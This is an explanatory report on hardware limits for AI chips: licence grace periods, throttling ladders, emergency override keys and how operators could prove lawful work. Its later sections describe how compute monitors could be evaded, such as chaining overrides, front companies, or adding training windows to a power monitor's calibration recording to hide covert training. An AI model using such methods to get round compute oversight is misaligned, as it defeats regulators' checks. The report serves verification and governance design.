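Long buffers can also inconvenience honest users when the total number of licences is fixed. Nvidia sells software that divides one chip among several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer and borrows a licence from a shared pool. If a machine stops without shutting down properly, its licence stays on loan for seven days, and NVIDIA (2025) acknowledges that the pool can run out. At ten such failures a day, 70 licences would be out of use at any time. Nvidia's remedy is to shorten the loan. A national quota of computing work could cause similar trouble if licences destroyed by a power cut counted towards it,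 because operators would then use up their quota without doing the work.

### A ladder of responses

When the buffer runs out, or a detection limit acts on a chip that has plenty of allowance left, some proposals would stop the chip completely. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a security module that would block a chip from operating if its licence or firmware were out of date. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that a limit could reduce a chip's abilities instead of removing them, and could restrict only one, such as memory transfers.

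Nvidia already slows chips in steps for commercial reasons. Its *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, which covers an older release of its products for virtual desktops and workstations, describes what happens when a virtual machine starts without a licence. The machine runs at full capability for 20 minutes. The software then caps the display at 15 frames a second and slows programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for running general calculations on its chips. After 24 hours, the cap drops to 3 frames a second and CUDA stops working.

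For AI and other computing work, NVIDIA's *Licensing* describes a sharper slowdown. An unlicensed machine again has 20 minutes before its computing speed drops to an idle level. A licensed machine that loses contact with the licence server also slows down after a grace period. Full speed returns as soon as a valid licence arrives. Nvidia enforces these limits in software to protect its sales, which is quite different from building a tamper-resistant limit into the chip, but the system shows that a gradual response with immediate recovery is practical. The grace period is short, though. If a power cut restarted the machines overnight while the licence server was down, they would drop to idle speed 20 minutes later.

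A regulator would have to deal with other triggers besides a missing licence. The ladder below matches each response to the triggers that seem to justify it. It combines published options, and no proposal sets it out in this form.

| Response | What the chip does | Triggers it suits | Cost to a lawful operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Runs normally and reports a problem | A failed location check, an outdated record or firmware version, a first flag from a workload classifier | Staff time |
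| Time to save the job | Runs normally until the operator has stored its work | Any trigger about to cause a slowdown | Usually under an hour |
| Lower speed | Runs at perhaps half speed | A licence still missing after the grace period | Late results |
| Restricted networking | Calculates at full speed but exchanges data slowly with chips outside an approved group | Repeated flags that suggest a very large training run | Small for the hospital group, severe for the weather centre |
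| Near stop | Runs at about 1% of normal speed, or only reports its state | Confirmed theft or deliberate tampering | Nearly everything |

**Warning.** A failed location check is weak evidence by itself, because a congested network can cause one. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports location checks, describes software that could go no further than a warning, because it could not change a chip's performance or disable it, even if somebody moved the chip. The group has an interest in making location checks sound harmless, but separating the checks from control over the chip is sensible. Staff could repeat a failed check from several servers over several days before considering a slowdown.

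*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* raises a harsher option, in which regulators could assume that any chip they cannot place outside a restricted country is inside one. Operators would then gain nothing by deliberately delaying a chip's replies to hide its location, but an honest operator with a poor connection would face the same assumption. The paper lists reducing false positives in location checks as an open question.

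Old firmware is a harder case. The hospital group would probably want to test a new version before trusting its results on patients' scans, which might take weeks. But as Petrie notes, one flawed release could let chips that never update escape the limit indefinitely. A warning with a deadline would suit both sides, with a long notice period for routine updates and a short one for urgent security fixes.

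An H100 has 80 gigabytes of main memory, so saving the job by copying everything on all 5,000 chips would require 400 terabytes of storage. Assuming the storage accepts 200 gigabytes a second, this would take about 33 minutes, so an hour would be enough for most operators. The regulator would give up little by allowing it, since even 100,000 chips at peak speed would do less than 4% of 10^25 operations in that time.

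The hour for saving work has to come before the chip stops. In the security-block design, the guarded logic could include the circuits that route data around the chip, so a halted chip might be unable to copy out its own memory. Petrie's firmware design has the same gap, since the chip halts when the allowance reaches zero, without giving programs time to finish saving. A warning when, say, 5% of the allowance remains would fix this. With a 6.8-day licence, the operator would get about eight hours' notice.

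An operator whose chips are not fully busy might hardly notice a cut to half speed. Nvidia's 2021 mining limit cut the speed of mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum by about half. It was triggered by features of one particular algorithm, a much narrower target than AI training, and anyone it slowed by mistake would have kept about half their speed.

Enforcement was poor. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that lacked the restriction. Mining software could recover about 70% of full speed by August 2021 and all of it by May 2022. A partial slowdown probably makes evasion easier, because an attacker can see from small changes in speed whether an attempt is working. This favours slowing chips when the most likely cause is a fault, such as a missing licence, but not when the regulator has good evidence of an attacker.

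**Restricted networking.** If the links between its chips were capped, the hospital group could still read scans, as long as each scan needed only one chip or a few. Training a model across thousands of chips would slow severely, so this response suits repeated flags from a workload classifier. The weather centre's simulations would also slow, so a classifier that mistook them for training would trigger almost the worst available response for the centre.

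The method may also be becoming less useful to regulators. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on chips spread across continents and joined by ordinary internet connections. The largest models are much bigger, but a cap that developers can work around would mostly inconvenience scientists.

### What a fall to 1% would do

According to Ansari, RAND, an American research organisation, proposed that a chip with an expired licence should fall back to 1% of its computing performance. The effect depends on the job. The table uses invented but plausible durations.

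| Speed remaining | Analysis of one scan, normally 10 seconds | Forecast, normally 1 hour | Training run, normally 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds | 2 hours | 60 days |
| 10% | 100 seconds | 10 hours | 300 days |
| 1% | 17 minutes | 100 hours | 8 years |

A forecast that takes 100 hours is useless, and so is a training run that takes eight years. The hospital group's chips, however, would still be of some use at 1% of normal speed. Together, its 64 chips could analyse about 230 scans an hour, if its software could handle the wait. Routine work could continue with a 17-minute delay, but an emergency scan could not wait that long.

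The fallback is also less strict than it appears for very large operators. A cluster of 100,000 chips at 1% does as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed. If the operator could coordinate them efficiently, the cluster would reach 10^25 operations in about 116 days. A percentage is therefore a poor way to set the floor, because operators with more chips keep more computing power.

A chip slowed almost to a stop, unlike one stopped completely, could still identify itself, respond to diagnostic queries and let staff recover their data. This works best if the limit slows arithmetic but not memory transfers. If a chip normally copies out its 80 gigabytes in 80 seconds, the same copy at 1% of normal speed would take more than two hours.

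Slowing some of the chips in a large job also slows the rest, because every step waits for the slowest chip. If one of the company's 5,000 chips fell to 1% of its normal speed, the other 4,999 would spend about 99% of their time waiting. Even at half speed, it would waste the equivalent of about 2,500 other chips.

When a job runs across several chips that depend on each other, stopping one chip would do less harm than slowing it. The job would fail visibly, and the operator could remove the chip and restart from the last saved state. A slow chip might go unnoticed for hours while engineers looked for a fault in their own program. Petrie's firmware sends an error message when it has no licence, and a throttled chip should also send one before it slows down. The operator could then move the chip to work that doesn't depend on other chips.

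### How long real work can wait

Training tolerates short interruptions best. When Meta trained the largest of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and still spent more than 90% of the time on productive training. A false trigger that stopped such a run for an hour would barely delay it if the program had saved its state. A week-long stop would delay the run by a full week even if its state were saved. Short interruptions matter more to the company's customers who use finished models, because they expect answers within seconds.

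The US National Weather Service runs its main global model four times a day and a short-range model every hour. If the weather centre kept a similar schedule and lost one global run, its forecasters could manage with a prediction six hours older than usual, but losing several runs in a row would seriously degrade the forecast. Even a slowdown could disrupt the hourly model, because a run that normally takes 40 minutes would take 80 at half speed and would not finish before the next one was due.

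Deadlines in clinical computing range from minutes to days. Software that looks for signs of a stroke is useful only if it reports within minutes, though a radiologist can still read the scan without it. Staff usually prepare a radiotherapy plan days before the first treatment, so a short outage may do no harm at that stage. There is less room for delay once treatment has begun. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists advises that, for patients with certain fast-growing cancers, interruptions should not extend the course by more than two days. Some treatment machines also recalculate the plan while the patient lies on the table, and that calculation cannot be delayed.

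The end of a grace period should therefore fall when somebody can act on it. British energy suppliers follow a version of this rule for households with prepayment meters, which cut off the supply when the credit runs out. Ofgem, the energy regulator, requires suppliers to offer emergency credit, often £5 or £10, and further credit to keep the supply on overnight and at weekends, when customers may be unable to top up. Customers repay the credit with their next top-up. Similarly, a chip whose licence expired on a Saturday could borrow two days of allowance from its next licence, so the regulator would lose little time.

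Extra time does not remove the cause of a cut-off. Citizens Advice, a charity, estimated that 3.2 million people in Great Britain ran out of credit on their prepayment meters in 2022 because they couldn't afford to top up. Emergency credit postpones the cut-off for these households but doesn't give them the money to avoid it. Similarly, a hospital with an expired licence can use a grace period to get a new one, but a classifier that flags a hospital's training program as suspicious will still flag it two days later.

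The terms below might suit the three operators. The times are judgements based on the kinds of work described, and a real operator would have to check them against its own schedule.

| Operator | Work that cannot wait | Work that can | Terms that would prevent most harm from an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | Emergency scans and replanning during treatment | Research, and plans for treatments some days away | Several weeks of stored licences, then half speed |
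| Weather centre | Each scheduled forecast | Research simulations | At least a week at full speed, with no throttling of single chips |
| Company | Answers to customers | Training, once saved | Two or three days at full speed, an hour to save, then a slowdown of training first |

The hospital group could better protect its urgent work by reserving eight of its 64 chips for it and never running research on them. A classifier would then have little reason to flag those eight. The limit would have to apply to each chip separately, because the precaution would fail if a regulator stopped all of an operator's chips after one flag.

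In the first version of Windows Vista, a computer that had not been activated in time entered a "reduced functionality mode", which let the user browse the web for an hour before logging them out. Microsoft eventually decided that this final step was too harsh. It removed the mode in an update in early 2008 and relied on repeated warnings and a plain black desktop instead. Microsoft could take this risk because an unpaid copy of Windows cost it only a sale. A regulator that feared a dangerous AI system would be much less willing to stop at a warning, so the weather centre could still reach the end of its grace period with a forecast due in an hour.

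## Emergency override keys

An override key is a signed, limited permission that restores a stopped chip at once, before anyone has decided whether the stop was justified. The weather centre could use one to finish its forecast while the regulator investigated. None of the designs described so far includes such a key, but a licence already has most of the parts needed for one.

Emergency overrides matter when spare licences don't help. This can happen when a classifier has flagged the work, a register lists the wrong owner, or a power cut has wiped the allowance of chips built to Petrie's later security-block design.

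### Building an override from a licence

The table compares what an override would need with what is in Petrie's 2024 licence.

| Part of the override | What it is for | In Petrie's licence? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip number | Prevents use on other chips | Yes |
| Amount of work | Limits what a cheat can gain | Yes, in clock cycles |
| Serial number | Prevents a second use | Yes |
| Signature | Proves who issued it | Yes |
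| Expiry date | Prevents hoarding | No |
| Trigger to suspend | Identifies the check that the chip should ignore | No |
| Reason | Lets a reviewer sort the cases later | No |

At 1.7 billion cycles a second, 72 hours of work comes to about 4.4 x 10^14 cycles, a little under half of Petrie's example licence.

Petrie's firmware rejects any serial number lower than one already used, so if the regulator issued override number 500 in January and the chip used licence 501 in February, the override would no longer work. Numbering the override 1,000,000 would avoid this, but using it would invalidate every ordinary licence in the chip's memory. Overrides therefore need their own series of numbers and their own permanent record on the chip. If the record used one fuse per override, 20 fuses would allow one override a quarter for five years.

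A second power cut would destroy the rest of the override, as it does with an ordinary licence. Splitting 72 hours into six 12-hour keys would limit the loss to 12 hours but would use six fuses instead of one.

An expiry date works only if the chip knows the date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests a secure clock or a cycle counter for timing licences, but a counter that stops when the chip is off cannot track the date. Clocks can also lose the date, as happened in the small devices described in *A Hybrid Edge-Cloud Architecture for Low-Latency Entitlement Verification in Resource-Constrained Devices* (2026), which had no battery for their clocks. After a power cut, the clock sometimes went back to its factory setting, which could make an expired permission look valid. The engineers had each device store the time of its last online confirmation and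 go online again if its clock ever showed an earlier time.

That fix would work badly for a hospital that lost power and network access together, because its chips would reject the override until they could go online. A battery to keep the clock running would solve the problem. The regulator could also leave the date out of the override and limit how many unused overrides an operator may hold.

In the security-block design, each restart produces new random numbers for the licences to match, so somebody would have to sign the override during the emergency. With a thousand blocks per chip, the hospital group would need 64,000 signatures. A device that made 1,000 signatures a second would take about a minute for the hospital group, 17 minutes for the weather centre and 83 minutes for the company. To use the override without a network, the hospital would have to keep a signing device on site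 that can approve only a limited amount of work. The blocks' public keys are part of the circuit, so the chip's designers would have to include the override key before manufacture.

Extra work allowance doesn't help against every trigger. If a classifier has stopped the chip, the override has to suspend the classifier, preferably leaving the other checks in place. If the chip discards its allowance whenever its two meters disagree, a faulty meter would make it discard the override as well, so the override would have to specify which meter to use. An override key can't restore a chip that has blown its own fuses.

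### What a cheat could gain

The main objection to overrides is that anyone doing forbidden work could claim an emergency. The table shows the most computation that one 72-hour override could yield, assuming each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. It compares this with the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations and with 10^26, the level at which a 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs. That order was revoked in January 2025, but Ansari cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26.

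| Operator | Chips | Work in 72 hours | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 | Overrides in a row to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group | 64 | 1.7 x 10^22 | 0.17% | 0.017% | 603 |
| Weather centre | 1,000 | 2.6 x 10^23 | 2.6% | 0.26% | 39 |
| Company | 5,000 | 1.3 x 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% | 8 |
| Very large AI developer | 100,000 | 2.6 x 10^25 | 259% | 26% | 1 |

Even at peak speed, a single override would do little to help anyone train a very large model on the first three operators' chips.

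A developer can get around the bound by saving a training run at the end of one override and continuing it under the next. With back-to-back overrides, the company would reach 10^25 operations in about 23 days and 10^26 in about 230. If it could use only one every 30 days, reaching 10^25 would take about seven months, or about 21 months with one a quarter. The chip itself should enforce the interval, since the person approving a request may not know about earlier ones.

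Even one override would allow the largest developer too much computation, so overrides, like grace periods, need a cap on total operations. Under the earlier cap of 10^24 operations, any operator with up to about 3,900 chips would get the full 72 hours. Petrie's licences count clock cycles, and newer chips do more operations per cycle, so the regulator would have to convert the cap into cycles separately for each chip model.

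Front companies would weaken this cap too. Twenty of them with 5,000 chips each could obtain 2 x 10^25 operations, although they would have to combine their work across sites. The issuer could watch for a sudden rise in requests, but honest operators would cause the same rise if the licence server really broke down.

The calculation also covers only training a model from scratch. Three days could be enough to finish a run that was almost complete or to adapt a finished model for a harmful purpose. Ansari lists such adaptation, called fine-tuning, among the known ways around training-compute thresholds. A cheat could also use a dangerous model that already exists. If a regulator had halted chips because of a newly discovered danger, a general-purpose override would be a serious loophole. Overrides during such a halt should probably cover only particular programs, such as the hospital group's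 scan-reading software, and a chip would need some way to recognise those programs.

### Who should hold the keys

| Holder | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | Minutes, even offline | It decides for itself whether there is an emergency |
| Its cloud provider | Minutes, if staff are on duty | It loses revenue while the customer is stopped, and it can't help operators that own their chips |
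| The chipmaker | Minutes to hours | It has a commercial reason to approve its own customers, and it may be in another country |
| A regulator on call | Depends on night staff | Its own mistake or breakdown may have caused the stop |

The hospital group has the best case for holding keys itself. The regulator could give it a few overrides in advance, valid only for the eight chips it reserves for urgent work. Each override would allow at most about 2 x 10^21 operations. Even if the group ran those chips on overrides all year, it would do about 2.5% of 10^25 operations, so the regulator would risk very little.

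The company should have to request a key each time, because one of its overrides is worth about 80 times as much as one for all of the hospital group's chips. It could still hold advance keys for any chips it rents to a hospital. The weather centre could hold one key in advance and request any others, since a regulator could check its published forecast schedule in a few minutes.

This suggests basing eligibility on the work and its deadline rather than the type of organisation, because a hospital's research program can usually wait, while a company may be running software that an emergency department depends on. Operators could register the chips, the program and the deadline beforehand, so that an official called at night only has to check a list. An unregistered operator with a sudden emergency would need a slower route in which a person assesses the request.

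Another option would make some requests unnecessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a "baseline ruleset" that a chip would fall back on when its licence expired. It would always allow computing on clusters too small to be dangerous, or specific programs that an authority had signed as safe, including commonly run simulations. The hospital group could then read scans without anybody's permission, and the weather centre could run a forecasting program that an authority had already signed.

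Nobody could reliably correct the baseline later, so a loophole in it would be permanent. A small cluster would also have to prove that it wasn't secretly part of a bigger one. A hospital running a signed program would presumably need new approval whenever it updated its software. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion paper, concludes that a baseline would be very challenging to build into early versions. Overrides would be needed at least until a baseline could be built in.

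### How many signatures, and what to do about silence

Requiring several signatures would protect an override against a stolen key, as it would a licence, but an emergency may not leave time to collect them. Suppose nine regulators hold keys. The table gives the chance of collecting enough signatures within an hour, first if each regulator has a 50% chance of answering, as might happen at night, and then if each has a 90% chance.

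| Signatures required | Each has a 50% chance of answering | Each has a 90% chance of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 2 of 9 | 98% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 of 9 | 50% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 25% | 99% |
| 9 of 9 | 0.2% | 39% |

Requiring two signatures instead of one slows an override very little, and a thief would need two keys. Requiring six, as under the two-thirds rule that Petrie suggested for ordinary licences, would fail three times out of four at night. The calculation optimistically assumes that the regulators' delays are unrelated. Regulators might share a public holiday, or several might refuse to answer during a political dispute.

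An override could reasonably need fewer signatures than a new restriction. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a similar rule. The chips would run firmware that expires after, say, three months, and lock down if no update arrives. Changing the rules would require every approver's signature, and most approvers would be major states. If they can't agree, a majority of them, or perhaps just one, could postpone the existing firmware's expiry.

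The extension is meant to stop any one approver from demanding concessions by threatening to let everybody's chips lock down. The threat would be strongest from a state that had secretly defeated the limit on its own chips. But if an extension needs only one signature, a state could publicly agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority makes that harder, though with only three approvers, any two could make the same threat against the third.

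Secret overrides would raise the same problem, because a government could issue them to a favoured company without other governments knowing. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues point out that a licence is itself proof that somebody issued it, but it is harder to prove that nobody issued one. The companion paper proposes keeping each signing key inside a secure device that gives every permission a serial number. Inspectors could then ask about any number missing from the published list. Chips could also report which permissions they had used, although a government could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit.

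Ansari leaves open what should happen when a signatory doesn't answer. An automatic release built into the chip, triggered after a set time, would also work for thieves, because the chip can't detect whether a regulator ignored a request or the operator never sent one. If every stopped chip allowed 72 hours of work once a quarter, a smuggler with 5,000 of them would get about 5 × 10^24 operations a year.

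The timer should therefore run somewhere else. An independent service could receive the request, record the time, forward it to all the signatories, and sign the release itself if nobody objected within, say, four hours. Two signatures would still release the chips immediately. A single objection could block the automatic release, but the objector should have to give a reason, or one hostile government could stop every request. The service would hold a valuable key, so it might be better to have two services and require both to sign.

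A four-hour wait would be too long for an emergency scan, so the hospital group needs keys in advance. The weather centre might miss one run of its global model, and most of the company's training work could easily wait that long.

Some keys will probably be stolen eventually, whoever holds them. If the chip itself limits the size and frequency of overrides, a stolen key does less damage because the thief still faces those limits. Petrie recommends using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one theft doesn't affect them all. If a batch contained 10,000 chips, a stolen override key could release at most 2.6 x 10^24 operations in each permitted 72-hour period.

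### How existing overrides have been used

Lenders to people with poor credit sometimes fit a car with a starter-interrupt device, which prevents it from starting after a missed payment. Many provide an emergency code that makes the car work for about a day. California requires certain used-car dealers to let a buyer start a disabled car in an emergency for at least 24 hours after the device first disables it. The driver doesn't have to prove anything, because the time limit means the lender loses only a day.

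Such a code helps only a driver who has it to hand. In 2014, The New York Times reported that a mother in Las Vegas who was three days behind on a payment couldn't start her van to take her sick daughter to an emergency room. A hospital could have a similar problem if the only person who knew how to load an override was on holiday, so operators would need to practise. Lenders do not appear to publish how often borrowers use the codes, so there is little evidence on whether the codes are abused.

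American regulators have also debated abuse of emergency overrides on alcohol ignition interlocks, which make a driver pass a breath test before the engine will start. In 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration proposed that any such override should work only once while the device was installed. The device would record the override and indicate that it needed service, and the override would not work if the interlock had malfunctioned.

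NHTSA (2013) summarised the replies. One supplier, Consumer Safety Technology, opposed all overrides because they gave a drunk driver "one free pass to drive drunk". Another, ACS, said that places that allowed overrides typically permitted one per service interval, not one per installation. LifeSafer objected to the rule about malfunctions, arguing that a driver should have an override when the device was broken. NHTSA dropped its requirements and left the matter to the states.

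LifeSafer's argument is stronger for chips, since a fault is one of the main reasons a lawful operator would need an override. Consumer Safety Technology's argument is weaker for chips, because a single drunk drive can kill someone, while one capped override for the hospital group allows only a tiny fraction of the computing needed for a large training run. The suggestion of one override per service interval also fits the calculation above, in which the interval between overrides determines how fast a cheat can accumulate work.

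Hospitals have the most evidence about misuse of emergency overrides. Many electronic record systems have a "break-glass" function, which lets a clinician open a restricted patient record in an emergency. According to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*, the clinician must give a justification, the system logs the access automatically, and somebody reviews it later. An override for AI chips would require nearly the same process.

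Patients can restrict who sees their information in My Health Record, Australia's national health record system, and clinicians can override those restrictions in an emergency. Monthly use of the override rose from 80 cases in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019, according to PortSwigger's *Audit finds centralized database puts patient privacy at risk*, citing a government audit. The system was expanding at the time to cover nine out of ten Australians, so individual clinicians may not have been using the override more freely.

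PortSwigger quotes the audit as finding that clinicians used the function as intended in only 8.2% of cases. *Third party minimum cyber compliance for My Health Record skipped* (2019) instead describes this figure as the share of emergency accesses that involved a record with any restrictions. If so, staff usually used the function when they had nothing to override, which suggests confusion or habit more than snooping. But needless uses still make the log harder to read. If the 8.2% applied to March 2019, about 17 of that month's 205 cases overrode a real restriction, and a reviewer would have had to find them among the rest.

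Emergency accesses were still only 0.1% of all accesses to the system. Emergency access can be far more common. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which 12,298 staff, about 45% of the system's users, used a similar function to open about half of 100,000 patient records. When nearly half of the staff need an emergency function, the ordinary permissions probably don't fit their ordinary work. Chip overrides could also become routine if a classifier kept flagging a laboratory's daily programs.

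Logging alone doesn't prevent misuse of emergency access. Australia's My Health Record system automatically notifies the agency that runs it of each emergency access, and staff must report even accidental use, as Avant's *Are you using the My Health Record ‘break glass’ function appropriately?* explains. The agency also asked healthcare organisations to explain each case in writing. The Australian National Audit Office still concluded that the agency couldn't be sure that every emergency access had respected patients' privacy, and the agency agreed to review its monitoring.

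The organisations using the system did not watch it closely either. In OAIC's *Handling of personal information*, a survey by the Australian privacy regulator, fewer than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs. Only 5% gave no authorised reason for using the override, but the reasons were self-reported. Misuse can lead to civil or criminal penalties, but these are unlikely to deter many people if hardly anybody reads the logs.

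A regulator could make the review harder to skip by replacing a used override key only after the operator submits a short report with the reason, the programs that ran and the chip's signed record of work done. The hospital group should start with at least two keys, so that it still has one if a second emergency occurs during the review. The reviewer would check only whether the emergency was real and whether the use stayed within the key's terms. The review panel would decide separately whether the original trigger was false, since a hospital could have a real emergency on chips that a classifier had correctly flagged.

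The reviewers' workload depends on how often the limits misfire. At the error rates in the earlier example, a classifier would stop about 75 lawful jobs a day at a single research centre. If each stop led to an override that took an hour to review, the centre would need about 13 full-time reviewers. They would soon approve requests without reading them, so a classifier with that error rate should not be allowed to stop chips.

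## What an operator can show to prove the work was lawful

An override gets the weather centre's chips running again but doesn't settle whether the trigger was false. The centre still has to collect evidence, and it should start with the evidence that is quickest to get, because a simple explanation such as an undelivered licence would end the matter. The table lists the evidence in that order. The times are estimates, since no regulator has yet handled such an appeal.

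| Evidence | Errors it can settle | Likely time | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error code and attestation report | Missing licence, old firmware, faulty meter | Minutes | What the chip computed |
| Licence and purchase records | Wrong owner or address in a register | Hours to days | What the chip computed |
| Job logs | Some classifier mistakes | A day or two | That the log is complete and honest |
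| Recorded signal compared with declared work | Classifier mistakes | About a week | What kind of undeclared work ran, if any |
| Rerun on neutral hardware | Classifier mistakes | Days to weeks | That nothing else ran alongside |
| Site inspection | Missing chips, wrong location, suspected tampering | Weeks | What the chips ran last month |

### Chip reports, records and job logs

The evidence an operator needs depends on what triggered the restriction, which the error code should identify. If a register wrongly lists a chip as out of date, an attestation report could show that the chip is current, but it usually doesn't describe the job the chip was running. For example, NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists only firmware and start-up settings for one of the company's network switch systems.

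Attestation can also cover the programs if the operator runs them in a sealed virtual machine. *C8s* (2026) describes a design in which the signed measurement includes the operating system and the software loaded with it. But the measurement only reflects the machine at launch, so if that software included a general tool for running scripts, the measurement would probably be the same whether the next script ran a forecast or trained a model.

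Operators who rent their chips can show their provider's records as well as contracts and licence receipts. Ansari notes that cloud providers already record chip-hours, chip types and network use for billing and fraud detection. The weather centre owns its chips, so nobody outside it keeps such records.

Job logs list which programs ran, when and on which chips, but the operator writes them and could falsify them. The operator could partly address this by sending an outside body a hash of each job list before the jobs run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. An investigator could later use it to confirm that nobody had rewritten the list after the alarm. The hash would not disclose the list's contents. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes doing the same for all traffic in and out of a data centre,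 so that an operator could later show that its declared jobs match the traffic.

### Comparing the recorded signal with the declared work

A classifier needs examples of training and of every lawful job that might resemble it. Kimpson's check of declared work, published in November 2026, needs only recordings of the operator's own work. The weather centre would have to show that the signal looks like its forecast, which is much easier than showing that it doesn't look like any forbidden work.

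1. A probe around the chip's power cable records the current about 200,000 times a second.
2. Software cuts the recording into five-second windows and calculates 25 features of each, which describe the pattern of the current but ignore its size.
3. A model learns what these features look like during declared work. In the experiment, this was a language model generating text, the same model processing prompts, and an idle chip.
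4. The model scores each new window by how much it differs from those recordings. Kimpson set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of windows exceeded in a separate set of declared recordings.

Kimpson measured the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, although its model was built without any examples of training. Those windows included training disguised in five ways, such as by running it beside permitted work or making its timing irregular. When the check ran continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds.

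In an appeal, investigators would record the forecasting program after the stop and compare it with the signal saved from the night in question. A match would be good evidence for the operator, because even training hidden beside declared work scored as different in Kimpson's tests. A mismatch would establish much less, because hidden training, open training and non-AI programs all scored between 0.66 and 0.71, and investigators could not tell from the score which of them had run.

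The recordings have to cover everything the operator does. When Kimpson left the idle chip out of both the recordings used to train the model and those used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor gave false alarms for 99.97% of idle time. He calls this a loud failure, because the false alarms reveal the gap. When he left idling out of only the training recordings, the threshold rose, and the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

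A dishonest operator could deliberately cause a silent failure by including training in the recording that sets the check's threshold. Adding 18 windows of training, or a minute and a half, to the 340 windows in that recording was enough to hide the best-disguised training run completely. Inspectors should therefore watch the recording being made. They should also test the finished check on disguised training. Ordinary training still set it off more than 99% of the time, so a test using only ordinary training would probably miss the tampering.

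Kimpson tested only one small language model and no weather code. Investigators would need about a week for the comparison, because recordings from one day transfer poorly to other days.

### Rerunning the job and inspecting the site

An investigator can test a job log by running the job again. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a procedure in which the operator supplies enough information for a mutually trusted data centre to repeat the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets two conditions for such a test. The declared program must roughly reproduce the declared results, and it must be impractical to produce a convincing declaration without running the program.

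Rerunning a random sample of a job's segments takes much less compute than rerunning the whole job. If an operator had invented a fraction *f* of the segments, rerunning *k* of them would catch at least one invented segment with probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. Ten reruns would almost certainly expose a job that was half invented, but they would catch a job that was 5% invented only 40% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take 59 reruns.

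A successful rerun still leaves the possibility that something else ran alongside. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss. The energy that a chip uses per operation varies, so a cheat could run the declared work as efficiently as possible and spend the saved energy on something else. If the declared work contains *C* operations, each costing between *r*₁ and *r*₂ units of energy, and the energy used for everything except calculation is uncertain by *E*, the limit is:

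hidden operations ≤ [(*r*₂ − *r*₁) × *C* + *E*] ÷ (lowest energy cost of a hidden operation)

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. The researchers measured these quantities on Nvidia A100 chips. The last column below applies their results to the company's 5,000 H100s, assuming they behave like A100s.

| What the investigator has | Work that could stay hidden, as a share of full capacity | Time for the company to hide 10^25 operations |
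|---|---|---|
| Power readings alone, worst case | 116% | 20 days |
| Power readings alone, against a schedule designed to match the expected energy | At least 41% | At most 56 days |
| Power readings, a rerun and the tightest other restrictions | 5.9% | 13 months |

The share can exceed 100% because hidden work may use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. This is a particular problem for the weather centre, because an A100 can do 32 times as many operations a second on 8-bit whole numbers as on the 32-bit numbers common in scientific computing. A short gap in a simulation could therefore hold a lot of hidden work, and the percentages in the table would not apply to the centre.

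**Site inspection.** Inspection is the best way to resolve a dispute over tampering or inventory, because inspectors can count chips, check serial numbers and look for damaged seals. A reliable location check could spare some operators the visit. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that owners could use one to show cheaply that they still have their chips. Inspectors cannot observe computations that have already run, but they can supervise the recordings and copy the logs.

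### Keeping the evidence confidential

A rerun requires the program and often its data. The weather centre can probably share both with another public body. The hospital group's scans belong to patients, and the company may hold model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) that its customers would never let it hand over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a government might guard such programs as closely as the locations of its nuclear weapons. Even a recorded signal may be sensitive. Kimpson and colleagues cite research that recovered details of a model's design from a chip's magnetic emissions.

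The hospital group could rerun its program on artificial scans, but that would test the program and not the job that the classifier flagged. A trusted execution environment offers another way. This is a sealed area of a processor that encrypts what it holds, keeps out even the machine's owner and signs a measurement of the software loaded into it. An appeal could use one as follows:

1. The investigator loads a comparison program into the sealed area.
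2. The hardware signs a measurement of that program, and the hospital group checks it against a version that its own experts have read.
3. The hospital group releases the key to its encrypted scans, software and results.
4. The program repeats the job and reports only whether the results match.

NVIDIA's products already support the third step. Its *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes releasing model keys only after a remote service has checked the machine. The seal does not prevent every leak, however. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* excludes flaws in the application from its protections, so a bug in the comparison program could still disclose a scan.

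Jobs that span several chips are harder to seal, though support has improved quickly. On H100 and H200 systems, NVIDIA offers a mode that covers eight chips but leaves the links between them unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt its memory. The newer B200 and B300 encrypt the links among up to eight chips, and the Vera Rubin NVL72 extends protection to a rack of 72, as VentureBeat reported.

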